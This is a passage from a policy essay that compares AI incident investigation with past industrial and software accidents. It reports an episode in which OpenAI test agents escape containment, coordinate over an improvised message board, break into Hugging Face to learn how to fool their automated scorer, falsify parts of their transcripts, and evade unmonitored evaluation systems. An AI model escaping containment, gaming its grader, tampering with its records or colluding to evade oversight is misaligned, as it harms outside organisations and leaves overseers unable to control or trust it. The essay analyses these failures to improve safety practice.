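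The law firm's findings of fact were detailed and often embarrassing to its client, so they deserve some trust. Its conclusion about intent deserves less, because it is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted and because a company under investigation has a lot to gain from being found disorganised rather than dishonest.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. It had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of that spending. Losing its permit harmed Cruise far more, because it took away the company's main market while rivals kept operating.

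### What the investigators had to work with

The NTSB has had a legal mandate to investigate transport accidents since 1967. The law also bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Uber took part in the investigation and supplied a comprehensive record of the trip. Its software was proprietary, so investigators needed the company's help to interpret that record. But they could check the car's movements independently because Volvo's recorders had captured much of the same data.

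Police also gathered evidence at the scene, where a test suggested that Herzberg had been visible much earlier than she appears in the car's dashcam video. In the video, she seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief first said that the crash would have been hard to avoid. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer who stood with a bicycle where Herzberg had been, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away.

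When Herzberg died, developers could choose whether to send NHTSA safety reports. By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 had sent one, although 62 held permits to test in California. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars. Because of that order, Cruise's omission broke the law and was not just bad public relations.

If the developer had kept the model and the logs, an investigator of an AI incident could run the model repeatedly on the same inputs to see how often it misbehaved. This would be better than re-enacting a crash. But the developer would usually hold nearly all of the evidence, with nothing like Volvo's recorders to check it against. This is a strong argument for giving an AI investigation board the power to demand records, as some researchers have proposed.

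### Safety practice and the crash record since

Self-driving developers have since adopted many of the older industries' methods. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, has set out what a safety case should cover since 2020. Aurora published its safety case framework in 2021 and completed a safety case before it began running driverless trucks on Texas highways in 2025. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has also described how it builds its safety case. The European Union has required makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system since 2022, but in the United States these methods have spread mostly without a federal requirement.

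Waymo has the most extensive record. It reported that in 127 million miles without a driver, up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. But the crash counts come largely from reports that NHTSA requires, so outsiders can check them.

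The record is much less informative about deaths. About 1.3 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause only one or two deaths over that distance. A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The record also doesn't show how much safety cases or management systems contributed, since Waymo's sensors and software also improved greatly over the same years.

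## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a frontier developer investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

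The fire on Piper Alpha destroyed most of the physical evidence and killed the senior managers. After the July attack, OpenAI still had the models, the staff and a written record of the agents' reasoning. Much less is public about why employees kept the tests running.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI gave the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
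|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found |
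| 7 July | | Resumed hacking tests |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the intrusion | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the attack the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

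By the end of June, people at OpenAI knew a good deal about what the agents were doing, but the knowledge was scattered. One team had seen the messages in May. On 27 June, the responders worked out that agents had improvised a message board. But on 5 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. This incubation period lasted about six weeks, while Turner described ones that lasted years.

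OpenAI's chronology does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. The test was meant to elicit hacking, so they may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that it was working. Outsiders don't know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, but it says this with hindsight, and letting the run continue may have looked reasonable on 27 June.

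The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had proof that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use.

### A near miss closed in two days

Before a company closes its investigation of a near miss, it has to decide that it understands what happened and has done enough to prevent something worse. OpenAI's responders blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the software's developer. They then restarted the tests, and the next day agents began to get out by another route.

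Lion Air flew its plane again the day after a near miss without learning how the crew had saved it. OpenAI's staff knew more than the airline did, and they repaired more. But they treated the event as a security breach in one system. Closing one exit did little to reduce the larger hazard, which was a population of agents that kept looking for ways out and told one another what they found.

A better inquiry in early July would have covered why the agents were doing this and what they had shared, and it would have taken longer than two days. Outside researchers who later studied the agents' behaviour needed six days on site over more than two weeks, with a great deal of help from OpenAI.

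The delay since May may also have made the agents more dangerous. According to OpenAI, the research model that led the attack was in training while earlier agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Unlike the tower at Texas City, a model in training can learn to repeat the behavior behind a near miss, which is a strong reason to stop a run while someone investigates.

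OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents working on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Those models also ran without some of the usual safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

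Stopping them also took time. OpenAI thought it had shut down every job involving the research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

### Commercial pressure or bad luck

Several current and former employees have said that OpenAI moves too fast. Robinson, who resigned that autumn, complained that the company relied on trial and error. Jan Leike, who led an earlier safety team and left in 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). California's lawsuit quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration will lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

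These accounts make commercial pressure plausible, but they are weak evidence about this accident. Leike had left two years earlier, and the warning about acceleration is about the direction of the technology rather than the decision to stop one test. At Texas City, investigators could trace a budget cut from head office to the maintenance department. Investigators would need to know who was waiting for the test results, and what the on-call staff thought would happen if they stopped the run, to make the same case against OpenAI.

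OpenAI's own explanation is mostly technical. The company attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments.

The Soviet delegation also called Chernobyl an improbable coincidence, but later investigations showed that the design had made much of it likely. OpenAI's three causes were not unusual either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the people who built the test had suspected that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI values persistence in its models, and it trains agents to communicate with one another. The scale of the attack was a surprise, but a company that gives many persistent, communicative agents tasks they can't solve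 should expect some of them to cooperate in cheating.

The same employee told Booth that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff always tried to patch the holes. This sounds like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, but one anonymous remark can't establish that. The remark is still evidence against calling the July attack an outlier, as is the number of incidents that OpenAI later acknowledged to California.

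### Three inquiries, one of them by compulsion

| Investigator | Who set the scope? | Main evidence | Who controlled publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own logs, models and staff | OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with staff | The researchers, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
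| California's attorney general | The state | Public documents and whatever OpenAI produces under subpoena | The state, through court filings |

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings and invited two nonprofit research groups to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has criticised AI safety cases. They expected to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse material that was far too long for three people to read.

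OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. METR could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but it had no mandate to examine why people had let the tests continue. A Three Mile Island inquiry with similar limits would have covered the stuck valve but not the earlier warning from Davis-Besse.

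OpenAI reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. The outside investigators at METR concluded instead that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. If METR is right, securing the solutions would have done little to remove the motive. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

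It also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Air-crash investigators can usually assume that the aircraft has not altered its own flight data. Investigators of AI incidents will need logs that agents cannot change and a second record to check them against, like the one Volvo's recorders provided in Tempe.

METR is unusually frank about its need for good relations with developers. It was aware that its conduct might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and it acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, however, and reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report saying so. This candour makes the findings more credible, but the pressure METR describes is also a good argument for using investigators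 who don't depend on being invited back.

### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, and that it misled the public about how carefully it contained and monitored its models. No court has ruled on these claims.

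According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or about a third. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is very different from one that attacks a company. California alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide those details and has answered subpoenas with public material and redacted descriptions of selected incidents.

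OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it will keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

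OpenAI is right that the problem is widespread. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal model gained unauthorised access. The company discovered this when a researcher received an email from the model. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

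That history helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. As in the tugboat case, a judge could find common practice among AI developers negligent. Incidents at rivals also made an escape easier to foresee. Those incidents do support OpenAI's complaint about fairness, because if a state sues the developer that has published the most about its failures, other developers may publish less.

California is suing under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, and it seeks restitution and the surrender of profits. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

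The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the OpenAI foundation and the company, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That penalty would equal about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at more than $40 billion a year in August. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the same formula would give $5 billion. A court order would probably affect safety more than a penalty near the lower figure, especially if it let someone outside OpenAI check the test environment.

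Other states are also investigating. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and several attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose the attack. Booth explains that California and New York laws set deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days for reporting critical incidents, but apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, but that the final text did not after lobbying by OpenAI and others. A threshold like this excludes most near misses, which are the incidents investigators most need to hear about.

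### Pauses, containment and a disputed reorganisation

OpenAI removed the test involved in the attack, cut off much of the research system's internet access and isolated the research model's parameters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* promises more isolated test environments, tighter control of model parameters and far more computing power for monitoring what agents write as they reason. The company is also centralising its response to incidents and building faster ways to stop a dangerous test. These measures address the failures of June and July fairly directly, because they help one group see the warnings more clearly and act on them faster.

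In early August, OpenAI also delayed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company considers a critical level, according to The Next Web. Some model work was still on hold when the technical report came out. By September, OpenAI was calling for safety cases during training. OpenAI lost time in a competitive market by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise would be.

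OpenAI argues that its ordinary product safeguards would have helped. In a later evaluation, these safeguards cut the models' tendency to compromise the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. As a crude illustration, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven agents in the attack instead of 700. But because the agents recruited one another, the number might have fallen further, or a few agents might still have found a way in and shared it. OpenAI also has to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do, which leaves containment as the main defence in those tests.

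OpenAI's disclosures have become more systematic. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that on 16 September the company described six more incidents, its first reports under a new framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Such a process might have brought together the scattered warnings of May and June. Whether the new process works will depend on what happens to people whose reports stop a test.

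The reorganisation of OpenAI's safety staff is harder to judge. On 11 July, while the undetected attack was under way, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president and that its head of safety was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. But OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still exists, with leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to the company's new head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists in different teams now handle different risks.

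A critical reading is that nobody below the head of safety has an overview of safety any more. The July attack involved hacking skill, a flaw in training and agents working together, so separate specialist teams could each have missed its significance. If the same executive has to deliver both safety and research, merging them is also the opposite of what the *Columbia* board recommended.

A favourable reading of the change is that people can file warnings with a central team and forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may hear about a strange alert sooner and understand it better. OpenAI delayed a model in August, after the change had reportedly happened, so it was still able to hold a model back.

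Safety specialists' independence matters more than where they sit. They can work beside engineers every day and still report to someone who isn't responsible for delivering releases. OpenAI has named its head of safety, but outsiders also need to know whether that person can halt a training run when the head of research objects.

### A board that does not need an invitation

METR has proposed a better procedure for the next incident, in which developers would systematically log misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them thoroughly. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour went away.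 METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could publish basic facts sooner.

This is a good description of the technical work, but companies could still decline to take part or limit its scope. A federal board modelled on the NTSB would remove that choice. It could demand records, order a developer to preserve its models and logs, and decide which questions to ask. In the July case, it could have asked the on-call staff about 27 June and interviewed the people who restarted the tests on 7 July.

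The NTSB isn't a regulator and can't fine a company or order a recall, so it has no regulatory record to defend. That independence would have been useful after Piper Alpha. The NTSB relies on technical help from the companies it investigates, but it controls the inquiry and writes the conclusions itself. Regulators can ignore its recommendations, and sometimes do. An AI board would have the same weakness, and there is currently no federal AI regulator to receive its recommendations.

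Speed would be a problem for an AI board. The NTSB took about 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, and by then an AI developer might have replaced the model several times. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report on a major accident within about a month. An AI board could do the same, and could warn other developers even sooner.

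The board would also need secure facilities, staff who understand the models, and a great deal of computing power. METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing power in six days on site, and the company under investigation provided it. Congress could require developers to supply this computing power to the board as a condition of operating, or could pay for it through a levy on all of them.

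A useful rule would have the board investigate any case in which a developer's agents enter another organisation's computers without permission, plus a sample of escapes that went no further. A rule based on deaths would have missed the Hugging Face attack. The board could not investigate 80 incidents at one company in depth, but it could read 80 short reports and choose the few that looked new.

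### Reporting without punishment

The July attack might have stayed a near miss if someone had sent a candid report to the right place in May. American aviation has had a system for such reports since 1976. Pilots and others can report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

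An AI version could protect the employee who advised against stopping a test, or who noticed strange messages and didn't pass them on. Those employees know the most about a near miss and have good reasons to keep quiet. Denmark's experience suggests that many more of them would report if they were safe from punishment.

Protecting the company is much riskier, because a developer could report every escape promptly, gain immunity each time and never fix the cause. It could also use confidentiality to hide a pattern from its customers and the courts. If reports to the board had covered all of OpenAI's incidents and nobody else could have learned about them, California might have had no way to compare OpenAI's public statements with what the company knew.

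Safety investigators' need for employees to speculate freely about what went wrong therefore conflicts with prosecutors' need for statements to use in court. California's suit shows the problem because it rests partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company lawyer who reads that complaint will be tempted to advise against publishing the next such finding.

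Yet OpenAI published both of them after California had opened its investigation, so the threat of a lawsuit did not silence it. But it allegedly withheld the full list of incidents. This suggests that a developer under legal threat will still publish what it chooses to, which helps its rivals learn but gives regulators a distorted picture.

American air-crash law separates the two purposes fairly well. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's reports in a suit for damages, but they can obtain the underlying facts and build their own case. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional crime, the FBI leads the investigation. An AI law could likewise shield an employee's account and an investigating board's analysis while leaving logs, models and test results available to courts.

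The July case shows where the protection should end. No employee should have been punished for a prompt report in May or on 27 June, and OpenAI should not have had to fear that a court would see that report. False statements should never be protected. After 5 July the company knew that agents had taken over one of its systems, so a regulator should have been able to penalise it if it restarted tests without an adequate review. Hugging Face, an outsider harmed by the agents, should have been free to claim compensation whatever OpenAI had reported.

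Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but so few frontier developers that a description of a model's behaviour could identify its maker. Detailed accounts of an escape could also help attackers. The board might have to share some reports only with other developers' security teams and publish the rest later with details removed.

Information alone may not be enough, either. METR's survey of 44 incidents, published in May with OpenAI's cooperation, included escapes from test environments, yet OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June. A report could have changed that decision only if OpenAI also had a rule that any sign of escape stops the run until someone outside the test team agrees to restart it.

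## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

OpenAI's conduct before the July 2026 attack resembles that of much older organisations. In every case in the table, somebody had a warning, and in almost all of them the people in charge were under pressure to save time or money.

| Case | Earlier warning | Competing pressure | Who was checking | Main sanction | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
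| Three Mile Island | Same valve fault at Davis-Besse | Unclear | A regulator that had discounted known faults | Temporary shutdown of similar plants | Industry inspections by INPO |
| Bhopal | Fatal gas leak in 1981 | Losses and cost cuts | A state whose banks held shares in the plant | $470 million; seven managers convicted | New environmental and factory laws |
| *Challenger* and *Columbia* | O-ring damage; foam loss | Launch schedule | NASA itself | No prosecutions | Redesigned joint, safety office |
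| Chernobyl | Control-rod defect found in 1983 | Factories' demand for power | A regulator without independence | Prison for plant staff | The idea of safety culture |
| Piper Alpha | Fatal accident in 1987 | Oil output | A ministry that promoted production | No prosecution over the deaths | Safety cases, new regulator |
| Texas City | Eight releases from the same stack | Cost cuts | OSHA, which rarely inspected | $21 million fine | New process-safety indicators |
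| Nimrod | Burst duct in 2004 | Cost cuts | The ministry itself | Ten people named | Independent military regulator |
| *Deepwater Horizon* | Misread pressure test | Late, over-budget well | An agency that also collected oil revenue | BP's guilty plea and fines | Agency split up |
| Uber | Manager's email five days before | Mileage targets | Arizona, which required little | Probation for the operator | Company changes, federal crash reports |
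| 737 MAX | Near miss, then the first crash | Competition with Airbus | Boeing staff acting for the FAA | $2.5 billion settlement | FAA approves each representative |
| OpenAI | Agents' message board seen in May | Alleged race with rivals | OpenAI itself | State lawsuit pending | Pauses, tighter containment |

Commercial pressure is hardest to find at Three Mile Island. Barkett and colleagues instead emphasise that operators there had become used to working around small faults without reporting them, because they could not treat every fault as a crisis. The pressure was more direct at Chernobyl. According to Kroll and colleagues, the plant delayed a test for many hours to keep supplying nearby factories, which had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The delay left the test to a late shift that did not recognise the danger.

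In most of the cases, the overseer was part of the organisation or had a stake in its output. OSHA had no stake in BP's refinery but still missed the danger, because it rarely inspected the site. Independence helps only if the regulator also has the staff and the will to act. California's regulator had both in Cruise's case, and suspended the company's permit about three weeks after the accident.

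Sanctions vary most, and they bear little relation to reform. Nobody prosecuted Occidental over the deaths on Piper Alpha, yet that fire led to the most thorough change in the law.

The pattern also appears outside industries with physical hazards. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing its model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company that rewrites a safety test after a bad result would make the same mistake.

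Perrow's objection that nobody visits the plants that did not explode applies to the whole table, which cannot show how often the same features occur without a disaster. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hazardous plants have a disaster, each after managers ignored warnings. If managers also ignored warnings at 90% of the safe plants, a plant with ignored warnings has a 1.1% chance of disaster, barely above the average of 1%. If they did so at only 10% of the safe plants, the chance is 9.2%. An inquiry into only the ten disasters could not distinguish these cases, because managers ignored warnings at all ten plants in both.

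Researchers can tell the difference only if they also study safe organisations, as the survey of American nuclear plants did. Barkett and colleagues chose famous disasters partly because organisations that have not failed keep comparable records private. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. But those studies were designed to examine normalisation, so they have a similar selection problem. The logs of agents' misbehaviour that METR proposed would be much better evidence, provided they included cases that caused no harm.

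### The Therac-25

Most of these accidents involved valves, seals and pipes, which makes them an uncertain guide to software. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is a closer precedent. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

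The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted its previous model, the Therac-20, with mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that prevented an unsafe beam. For the Therac-25, it left out many of these and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years. AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983 but excluded programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

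The first known Therac-25 overdose burned a woman in Georgia with perhaps 75 to 100 times the usual dose. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread its beam, and the company's engineers said it could not. Seven weeks later, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped with an error message and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, as operators routinely did. The machine stopped five times in all, displaying "no dose" each time, but the patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical treatment is about 200. At another clinic, the machine reported about 40 dose faults on some days, so operators had learned to ignore them.

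AECL could not reproduce the fault at Hamilton. It blamed a switch, modified the design and claimed the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, while admitting it was unsure of the cause. The Canadian regulator told AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault. AECL instead let operators press "proceed" three times rather than five. The regulator also asked for an independent device to check the position of a critical part, but AECL did not install one at the time.

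After two more overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in spring 1986, AECL found a software error. The Therac-20 had the same error, but its hardware interlocks prevented it from hurting anyone. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system and not of the software. Correcting the error was not enough, because a different software error caused another overdose in Washington state nine months after the second one in Tyler. AECL finally added hardware safeguards in 1987.

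An AI model can likewise be harmless in a chat window and dangerous once it has passwords and a network connection. The Therac-20 is good evidence for using barriers that work regardless of what the software does.

Meetings among the Therac-25's users also pushed AECL to act. US rules at the time did not require hospitals to report accidents, and a government study found that the Food and Drug Administration, the medical regulator, heard of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Clinics learned of the overdoses mostly from one another. Companies that use AI agents could likewise push AI developers to act, if their contracts let them compare incidents.

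### How little testing can prove

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even that much real testing would have proved little.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude from a test without failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, and the program has run for a time *t*₀ without one, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without one is:

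*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance that it will run for another 9,000. Aviation authorities want critical systems to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would have to run a program for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance that it will last another billion. Testers who are already confident in the program need less evidence, but most of their final confidence comes from that initial belief.

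Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give a similar example. Suppose flight software has a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

Correcting errors as they appear improves reliability less and less, because the most frequent ones appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers needed almost 12 times as much running time to make the program 3.6 times as reliable. Any correction can also introduce a new error, so earlier hours without failure become weak evidence that the corrected program is reliable.

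Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly, and AI partly fits it. A developer can run millions of test conversations in parallel, but its customers will soon run more. Suppose an agent completes 10 million test tasks without a serious failure, and customers then give it 10 million tasks a day. With no other evidence, the formula gives a 50% chance of a serious failure on the first day and a 97% chance within 30 days.

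By the time Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), computers had become fast enough to run much longer simulated tests. They thought this shifted the doubt to the test itself, especially to whether it judges the program's answers correctly. This doubt is greater for AI, because another AI model often judges the answers.

A good record with earlier products adds only modest evidence that the next one will be safe. Under a rule in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. A developer whose last ten models were all safe could put the chance that the next one is safe at 11/12, or about 92%, provided it resembles the others.

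Experts disagree about whether to use probabilities for software. Leveson (2017) opposes it in *The Therac-25*. In 30 years of investigating software accidents and reading reports on them, Leveson found that in every case a probability estimate had persuaded managers the accident could not happen. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine programme, accepts only verifiable evidence, which rules out such estimates. Littlewood and Strigini reply to critics of probability by arguing that a calculation is useful when it reveals how little anyone knows.

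In practice, both positions support the rule that nobody should approve a system based on a number the evidence cannot support. British nuclear inspectors applied a version of this rule in draft guidance in 1991. Plant operators could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed, so they had to add a separate safeguard if a plant needed better protection. A similar limit would suit AI. A developer could cap the reliability it assumes for a model's refusals, whatever the tests show, and rely on containment for any further protection it needs.

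Adding a second AI model to monitor the first is less reliable than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If each model misses 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 10,000. But in experiments, separately written programs often failed on the same difficult inputs. If the second model also misses half of the actions the first one misses, both will miss 1 in 200.

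### What the differences change

Refinery parts corrode, so inspectors can look for wear and compare each part with thousands like it. Software has its faults from the start, and each update can add more. Routine inspection and a long service record are therefore much less useful for AI. A more useful precedent is the offshore rule that an operator needs fresh acceptance before a major change, but AI products change too often for a full review each time. Developers and regulators would have to agree in advance which changes count as major, such as giving an agent access to new tools.

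Leveson attributes almost all software accidents to flawed requirements, with the coding errors in the Therac-25 as an exception. Nobody writes complete requirements for a trained model. An inspector can check that a relief valve opens at the right pressure, but no document states how a chatbot should answer every question. The lack of a complete specification weakens any practice that compares a product with its specification, including much of aircraft certification. It also makes normalisation of deviance harder to recognise, because AI development has few mature standards to deviate from.

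Developers can still specify the system around the model. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful. For example, an inspector can test the claim that an agent has no route to the internet far more easily than the claim that the agent is safe.

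If a model can recognise a test, its test results become weaker evidence, and so do the audits and safety cases that rely on them. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an industrial precedent. The company admitted in 2015 that their software detected emissions tests and limited pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and monitoring AI in real use remains valuable for the same reason. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written the software and could explain it, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests.

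An oil fire threatens people nearby, but a flawed model can reach customers all over the world on the same day. AI has no real equivalent of evacuation plans or safe distances, but developers can release a model gradually. Barkett and colleagues want positive evidence of safety to be required at each stage, because a release that continues unless someone objects would reverse the burden of proof, as NASA did. Developers can withdraw a model from their own servers within hours, which gives them an advantage over aircraft makers. They lose that advantage if they publish the model's parameters or someone steals them.

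The shortage of data on major AI accidents makes insurance pricing and ALARP calculations less reliable. It also makes near-miss reports more important, and there are many near misses to report.

Other technologies, like AI, can be hazardous during research. Chernobyl exploded during a test, and the car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a prototype. A certificate for a finished product, like the one the FAA gives a plane, would come too late for an AI model that causes harm in training or testing, but regulators could license the site where a developer trains and tests its models before that work begins.

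Foreign competition is the hardest difference to overcome, because a strict licence or a long pause puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when its rivals abroad face neither. In aviation, each country decides which planes may fly there, so China could ground the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. A country could also ban a foreign AI model from its market, but the developer could still run experiments at home. Foreign competition matters least for practices that take little time, such as incident reporting and tamper-proof logs.

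### How much to borrow

Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate how new AI is. Engineers have always had to deal with complex systems that surprise them. On one space shuttle mission, a cracked diode behaved like a capacitor, and the control modules then read the same sensors differently. Ordinary engineering could deal with even this strange fault. In their view, surprising behaviour from AI usually means its builders did not understand it. They think the belief that AI is new has led developers to abandon established practices such as writing down requirements.

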